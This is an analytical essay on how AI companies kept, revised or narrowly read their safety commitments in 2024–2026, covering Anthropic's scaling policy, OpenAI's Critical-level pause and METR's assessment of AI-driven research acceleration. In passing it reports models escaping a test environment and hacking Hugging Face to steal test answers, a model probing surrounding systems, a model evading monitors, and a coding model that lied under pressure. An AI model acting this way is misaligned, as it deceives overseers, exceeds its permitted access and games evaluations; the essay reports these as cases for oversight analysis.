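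Williams and Freund emphasise that the rewrite left the existing ASL-3 protections in place. They also note that Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost.

### The critics' case

Critics mostly object to the way Anthropic had described its promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly before it had to choose between a pause and a release. But he thinks a company should still face consequences for breaking a promise that was foreseeably unworkable, even if breaking it is right.

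There is good evidence that staff described the policy as binding. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. A critic complained online that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

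Hubinger still defends that reply, saying that he was explaining what the policy required and never claimed that the company would not change it. Habryka compares this to a website that tells a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Hubinger's defence fits his literal words, but a reader who wanted to know what Anthropic would do could easily have taken the reply as reassurance.

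Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new policy and thinks critics have read too much into Hubinger's comment. But he agrees that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than was justified. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those responsible. Since he supports the new policy, he had little reason to concede this unless he thought it was true.

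It is less clear how much people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Thomas that Anthropic had used it to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but said its purpose had been to make regulation easier by showing that such rules could work. Karnofsky has said he saw surprisingly few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. Critics could strengthen their case by collecting such accounts, though people may not want to discuss their career decisions in public.

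Some critics had predicted the outcome. Habryka had told Anthropic staff that they would be unable to protect their models from state hackers and would eventually change the requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had called the policy empty. Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause. By April 2026, according to Mowshowitz, traders put the chance at around 0%.

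These predictions don't all support the same explanation. Yudkowsky expected AI companies to drop promises once keeping them required large sacrifices. Habryka expected Anthropic to drop this one because he thought no company could keep it and stay competitive, and he thinks dropping it was the right decision. Both predictions came true, so we can't tell from the outcome which explanation is correct.

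The critics also point to financial incentives. Habryka argues that the policy made it socially acceptable for people worried about AI to work at Anthropic, where senior employees have become very rich. A long pause would have threatened that wealth. This gives outsiders good reason not to rely on Anthropic's judgement that a pause would achieve nothing, though it doesn't make that judgement wrong.

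### The three options

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options once it believed that it could not provide the required safeguards in time:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause. It would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause. But that would give it a reason to claim that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot.
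- It could drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures, such as regular public risk assessments.

They prefer the last option because they think an honest account of the company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause meant the promise had always been conditional. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will now attract less attention.

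The argument is a good one against keeping the old text unchanged, but Anthropic had more than three options. It could have kept a promise to pause but limited the pause to a period long enough for outsiders to examine the evidence. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did.

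The objection to the escape clause also applies to version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic may still justify releasing a risky model partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. It then has to publish a comparison with its competitors, and the board and the Trust have to approve the risk assessment. This makes such a release harder than an ordinary one, but the company still has a reason to make its own contribution look small.

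### Learning, competition or an empty promise?

Anthropic's discovery that dangerous abilities were harder to measure than it had expected may have strengthened the case for the rewrite, but it can't have prompted it. Karnofsky started to push for the rewrite in February 2025, and Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussions of something similar that January. The company later switched on ASL-3 and spent nine months trying to find out how dangerous its model was.

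The difficulty of security wasn't new either. Anthropic now cites a 2024 RAND report on this point, but it had already cited that report in version 2.0, where it called the required safeguards "achievable". Karnofsky says that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought security against states was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He assumed companies would object to anything impossible, or that someone would find a solution later.

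The company's view of politics changed more clearly. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like". This was an error, and it makes sense to reconsider a plan that relied on government help. But Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that people need a commitment most when conditions are unfavourable. In 2023, Anthropic did not tell readers that its promise depended on favourable politics.

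Competition explains much of the rest, and Anthropic admits this. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But there is no sign that Anthropic changed the policy to release a particular model or respond to a particular launch. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It also kept the ASL-3 protections, which cost money and annoy some customers.

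The change looks more like time inconsistency. In 2023, a pause was a distant possibility, and the promise helped Anthropic recruit staff and influence other companies' policies. By 2026, Anthropic already had those benefits, and its leaders thought they might have to pause within two years. They had known about careless competitors from the start, and had written a footnote refusing to use them as an excuse. Kydland and Prescott's model would predict a reversal at about this point even if nobody had learned anything new. Anthropic's reasons may still have been sincere, because people in this position can come to believe that the old plan was a mistake.

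The claim that the promise was never binding is partly true. Anthropic always said it might revise the policy, and no outsider could enforce it. But the company had also called the constraints "binding", promised to prepare its finances and told the British government that it was acting unilaterally. Even in version 3.0, Anthropic described its old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is stronger than the 2024 escape clause justified, and it makes it hard to argue that readers had simply misunderstood.

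Anthropic's promise to pause was real, but the company was free to withdraw it, and did. The promise had an escape clause, which Anthropic could use only if it had a dangerous competitor, acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. By Anthropic's own account, its rivals had not yet put it in that position. But the board could approve a new policy without meeting any of these conditions, so the escape clause could not hold the company to its promise.

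## Have other AI companies kept their safety commitments?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to act on it. Other companies have kept some promises that required some sacrifice. In August 2026, OpenAI held up its largest training run while it strengthened its safeguards, and most of the companies that agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework have done so. But OpenAI seems not to have delivered the computing power it pledged to safety research, and xAI released a model that lied far more often than the company's own limit allowed. In other cases, companies changed the promise first, or interpreted it in a way that let a release go ahead.

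### What the compliance studies found

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect model weights and publish reports on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

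The average score was slightly over half. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it would score the same as one that did nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Other scores are too high. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway because it advertises the models.

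In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked their compliance that month. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of the sixteen companies had not met every part of the promise. This is a strict test, because a company could fail it by leaving one element out of its framework.

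Companies have a better record on the simpler matter of having a framework at all. By December 2025, METR's lists of companies with frameworks or similar documents had included all but four of the original sixteen: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026. The index's reviewers also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

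For that index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it keeps its word. A company that promised very little and kept its promises would still get a poor grade. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute that runs the index campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

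### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over the next four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left, and OpenAI broke the team up. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

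OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the pledge. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That version is much easier to meet, because safety efforts could include everyday work such as filtering harmful requests.

The original wording also let OpenAI claim that most of the computing power was still to come before mid-2027, because it didn't say how much OpenAI would provide each year. But OpenAI had already disbanded the team that was supposed to use that computing power. Based on the reported facts, this looks like a breach, though outsiders can't prove it without OpenAI's accounts.

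OpenAI also came first in the White House study, which covered the same period. The study did not count the compute pledge because that pledge was not among OpenAI's commitments to the White House. A company can therefore do well on a broad list of promises and still fail to keep an expensive one.

### Promises that companies rewrote

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its rules on releasing dangerous models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the new rules, it could release a "High" risk model with suitable safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. A dangerous model could already have passed if its safeguards were strong enough.

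The new exception for competitors was a bigger change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards further when the other developer's are weaker.

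OpenAI made this revision openly. It mentioned the new approach to competitors in a published change log, and said it wanted to reinforce responsible practices across the industry if another company released such a model. It did not use the exception to justify releasing its most dangerous model in 2026.

The same update removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation".

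In its best-known reversal, Google dropped its promises not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It had made them in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, and left them out when it published new AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika justified the new principles by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Google announced the new principles openly, but did not say in the announcement that it had dropped the weapons pledge.

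OpenAI had been quieter about a similar change in January 2024, when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. The news site *The Intercept* noticed the deletion. OpenAI said it wanted to make the rules clearer, and it kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

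In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its "critical" risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. The institute's July 2026 index lists Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside Anthropic as companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Some of them cited what competitors might do, which one reviewer called a "moving goalpost".

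The companies were still adding to their frameworks during this period. Google DeepMind (2025) expanded Google's framework in September 2025, and in April 2026 Google added a new kind of threshold called a Tracked Capability Level. Meta's framework now describes in more detail how the company identifies risks. But the index's reviewers still could not tell who at Google could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

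### Promises that companies read narrowly

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Before OpenAI uses such a model widely in-house, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

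The framework has a table with one column for dangers and another for the safeguards they require. A condition about independence appears only in the dangers column, in a passage about models getting around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The critics' reading is more natural, since anyone checking the company's duties would look in the safeguards column, but the passage gives OpenAI's reading some support.

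OpenAI had less excuse for waiting until after the release to explain what the rule meant. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity beforehand (Fortune, 2026). Writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher adds that OpenAI had no robust way to measure whether a model could work independently for long. OpenAI therefore relied on an exception without being able to show that the model qualified for it.

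Google faced a similar dispute the same month over Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. An updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for these tests, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests applied. Google later said that it had done additional tests and that they confirmed the release was safe.

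A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects, based on the timing, that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. Even if Google's account was right, more than doubling a score is hard to describe as anything but a material increase in performance.

### A limit on lying

xAI's rule was much more precise. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise treat as true. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time.

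xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for writing code. Gallagher replies that lying may be more dangerous in a coding model, since such models often carry out tasks on their own and a dishonest one could mislead the people supervising it. xAI had not changed the text first, so this was a plain breach of the limit, defended with an exception that xAI announced only when it needed one.

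A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. The limit may have influenced xAI, or the score may be a coincidence. Either way, a model that lies almost half the time is hardly honest, and xAI itself chose the limit that allowed this.

The framework's introduction also made its thresholds and procedures optional. According to METR, the introduction described them as ones that xAI "may utilize". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI still had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release.

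### Late documents

xAI had also missed the Seoul deadline in substance. The framework it published in February 2025 was a draft consisting largely of placeholders, and a fuller version took another six months.

Google's best-known delay in publishing safety information was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available to the public in March 2025, published a short safety document about three weeks later, and added more detail after that. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

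Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and had promised at Seoul to be open about how it assessed risks. Neither promise set a deadline for publishing a report, so the delay went against the purpose of the promises more clearly than their wording. People most need a safety report when they start using a model, and calling a widely available model "experimental" doesn't make it less dangerous.

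### OpenAI's pause in 2026

The level above High in OpenAI's framework is Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

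In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Several experts told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*) that this seemed to meet the Critical definition. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, also noted that the definition required exploits "of all severity levels", and that those used in this attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether the models were Critical.

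OpenAI did slow its development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, Astra, and paused any work on it that did not meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required this slowdown. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

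On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI had therefore not given the rating to either of the models in the July attack. It released Astra on 3 September, initially restricting the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Accepting these burdens is better evidence that a company will keep a promise to stop than published frameworks are. Yet OpenAI let some work on Astra continue throughout the halt, saying that it met the new rules. The framework had a detailed security standard for High models but none for Critical ones, so outsiders had no published standard for judging whether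 the halt could end. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing the update as future work.

OpenAI also judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough. In simulated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models from the July attack, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

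OpenAI also said in August that it intended to involve outside organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that it had brought in METR and three other groups to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring.

### Did the wording make a difference?

| Promise | Wording | Did the company change the text first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
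| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for Superalignment | A number, with no yearly schedule | No | Probable breach |
| xAI: limit on lying | A number on a public test | No | Plain breach |
| OpenAI: no release above "medium" risk | A rating that OpenAI gave itself | Yes | Open revision |
| Google: no AI for weapons | A ban without exceptions | Yes | Partly open revision |
| OpenAI: no military use | A ban without exceptions | Yes | Quiet revision |
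| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards | A duty, with a possible condition elsewhere | No | Narrow reading |
| Google: new tests for major updates | "Meaningful" and "material" changes | No | Narrow reading |
| Google: safety reports on new models | A duty without a date | No | Late report |
| Sixteen companies: publish a framework | A fixed date | No | Mostly kept, with some missed deadlines |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | A trigger and a condition for resuming | No | Largely kept |

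xAI broke its promise, but the precise wording let outsiders see the breach by comparing two numbers. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think were about what a phrase meant, and nobody had the authority to settle them. OpenAI's promise of computing power shows that a number alone is not enough, because only OpenAI could see how much it had provided.

The companies that had banned military work outright rewrote their bans when they wanted to do that work. If a ban has no exceptions, a company can't do the banned work without either rewriting the ban or breaking it. OpenAI's promise to halt allowed it to resume once it met a condition that its own engineers could meet within weeks. That may be why it did not need to rewrite the promise first.

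Ten cases can't establish any of this. Most involve OpenAI or Google, and several became public because one watchdog group was looking for failures. Companies probably kept many other promises that nobody wrote about. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, xAI would presumably call its breach a narrow reading.

The wording may not have been the main reason OpenAI paused. Its models had just broken into another company, and experts were publicly asking whether it would follow its own rules. California law now required it to follow the framework it had published. Any of these could have led it to pause, whatever the framework said about resuming.

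The pause was also short. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and its largest run for longer, then released Astra less than a month after announcing that the model might be Critical. Anthropic's leaders had feared a pause that could last for years, and none of these ten promises made a company face one.

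## How should a trigger be defined and measured?

OpenAI halted some work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had defined that level differently, it might have halted the work earlier or not at all. A trigger needs several things to work, and many disputes over safety frameworks arose because one of them was weak or missing.

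| What a trigger needs | Question it answers | A case where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the harm | Why does this level matter? | xAI's limit on lying allowed a model that lied almost half the time |
| A measure | What would show that a model has reached it? | Google and its critics disagreed about what counted as a "material increase in performance" |
| An allowance for error | What happens if the result is unclear? | Anthropic's biology tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high |
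| A decider | Who judges the result? | OpenAI explained what its misalignment rule meant after it had released the model |
| A date | When must they judge it? | OpenAI's pledge of computing power had no yearly schedule |
| A bearable consequence | Can the company afford to admit it? | Anthropic's staff felt pressure to find their models below the next thresholds |

These requirements can conflict. Anthropic now defines its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons as the point at which a model could replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to making them. It has in mind a few hundred specialists, a team with millions of dollars, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. This threshold is closely tied to the harm, but nobody can directly test whether a model has reached it, and the quick biology tests are only loosely tied to the harm.

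Anthropic had the same difficulty with its automated research threshold, which covers AI that replaces its researchers or about doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, the company decided it had met this threshold. Outside reviewers had spent weeks examining the evidence, so the case shows in unusual detail how a company decides whether it has reached a trigger.

### How the threshold changed

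Anthropic worries that if AI speeds up AI research, every other dangerous ability could arrive very quickly. Version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, set two thresholds for this. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it caused a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024.

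Anthropic measured that progress in effective compute, computing power adjusted for how efficiently a company uses it. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, growth in a year.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, covered automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, though Anthropic's tests still concentrated on AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which followed in April, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation caused a substantial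 part of it and that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration.

By version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic had made the doubling harder to establish. Progress now had to be twice as fast as expected and also twice as fast as the company's best extended run without much help from AI, and that run had to cover at least three generations of models. Further acceleration now had to seem "likely" rather than just possible.

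Adding the best past run makes sense because an ordinary year can look like a doubling if it follows a slow one. But Anthropic tightened the definition while its own measurements were approaching the threshold, which is when outsiders should be most suspicious of such a change. It declared the threshold met four months later, so the change did not let it avoid the question for long.

Replacing the period from 2018 to 2024 with an imagined present also made the threshold harder to measure. Researchers can estimate a past growth rate from records, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be improving its models today if its researchers had no AI to help them. The imagined pace is closer to what the company cares about, because it separates the effect of AI from the effect of hiring people and buying chips. But even people with all the data could disagree about what that pace is.

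### What a doubling involves

Doubling the pace of progress is a much bigger change than it sounds. Anthropic illustrates this with a company that triples its computing power every year and also becomes three times as efficient at using it:

*one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in effective compute*

*two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth*

Because growth compounds, doubling the pace turns a 9-fold yearly gain into an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain would fall far short.

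Suppose the company can't buy chips any faster, so computing power still triples in a year. Doubling overall progress would then require efficiency to improve 27-fold in that year, which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3). The company would therefore have to triple the pace of its software research.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, takes this reasoning further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra estimates that software progress would need to be two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, so making them faster has a limited effect. In a simple model where researchers' work and computing power matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so researchers would have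 to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Staff at Anthropic said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match striking, but the polls are weak support. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

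If Cotra is even roughly right, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of this threshold. By the time the company reached it, AI would already have transformed the work. Because that is late for a warning, it is important to notice quickly when the threshold has been crossed.

### Was it less than two?

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence was inadequate. The argument relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. It asked for more leading indicators, which are measurements that change before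 the outcome they are used to predict.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

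The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to call this about 2.

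The public report gave the figure as "less than 2", so readers could not tell whether it was 1.2 or, as was the case, 1.97, which was almost at the company's threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

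METR published a longer study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

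Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. The benchmark part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

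| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to compare easy tasks with hard ones. Most of METR's alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR could not determine why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

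Cotra read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion depends on the baseline. METR compared the present with an earlier period and noted that slow progress before late 2025 might exaggerate the change. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with how things would be now without AI.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The actual pace is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times the pace without AI, so on this comparison METR's central estimate falls short of a doubling. The 80% is subjective and METR was very unsure of it, so this doesn't prove that Cotra is wrong. But two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

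### Evidence that comes too late

A benchmark trend is a lagging indicator, because it changes only after the research that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the pace of a company's research starting in January. The first model to benefit finishes training in June, and the company needs another two models to distinguish a new trend from one lucky jump, so it might not confirm the doubling until the following January. By then, it has made two years of progress at the old pace and lost time that the threshold was supposed to give it to prepare.

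METR reduced the delay by dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, instead of the day the public could. This also added models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's model reports. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

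Leading indicators, such as results from early stages of training, forecasts for future models, and the share of research that AI carries out, arrive sooner, but someone has to work out what they imply for the pace of progress. The staff polls came early and produced a figure of 12, while METR estimated 2 for the models themselves. If Anthropic had used the polls alone, it could have declared the threshold met long before the models were improving twice as fast.

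METR's assessment also had a gap that more speed would not have closed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress might be slower on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Much research is messy because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running. The benchmark index could therefore overstate how close AI is to speeding up its own development without limit. However, METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back.

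### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic next discussed the threshold in documents for investors. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing's paragraph on the threshold with the two amendments that followed.

In the original document, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it amended the document to say that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's two reports came out three days later.

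On 9 November, Anthropic published the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and said the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The next day, in a second amendment, the company announced its determination that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on its expectations for later models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

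The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this by letting Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because the other evidence for this trigger comes late. If the company expects its next models to arrive at twice the usual pace, it would be odd to wait for them before taking precautions.

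But expectations are much harder to check than test scores. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The definition also sets no date by which Anthropic must decide. METR thinks the models of 15 July may have crossed the threshold, and the determination came almost four months later. At twice the normal pace, almost eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time.

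Meeting the threshold was easier for Anthropic to bear than a pause would have been, because none of its planned responses requires it to stop training. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematically check how its models behave. It also aims to be better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than the outside testers it pays to look for them.

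This fits the theory that companies report bad news more readily when the consequences for them are smaller. Under the old policy, the same determination might have committed Anthropic to a pause. But this isn't a clean test of the theory, because other things could have prompted the announcement. The acceleration may have become too large to deny, METR had just published its findings, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it misleads investors.

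### What the redactions hid

Anthropic decided what METR could publish, though METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said this was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and used that right to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

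Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same, which would increase the danger the threshold is meant to detect. The details would also be valuable to competitors, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to hide them even without that danger. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged both considerations and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

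The missing material covers the questions the determination depends on. Anthropic based its determination on expectations about future models, but METR could not publish forecasts for them. According to Cotra, the redactions also cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the faster pace. Mowshowitz says they also cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

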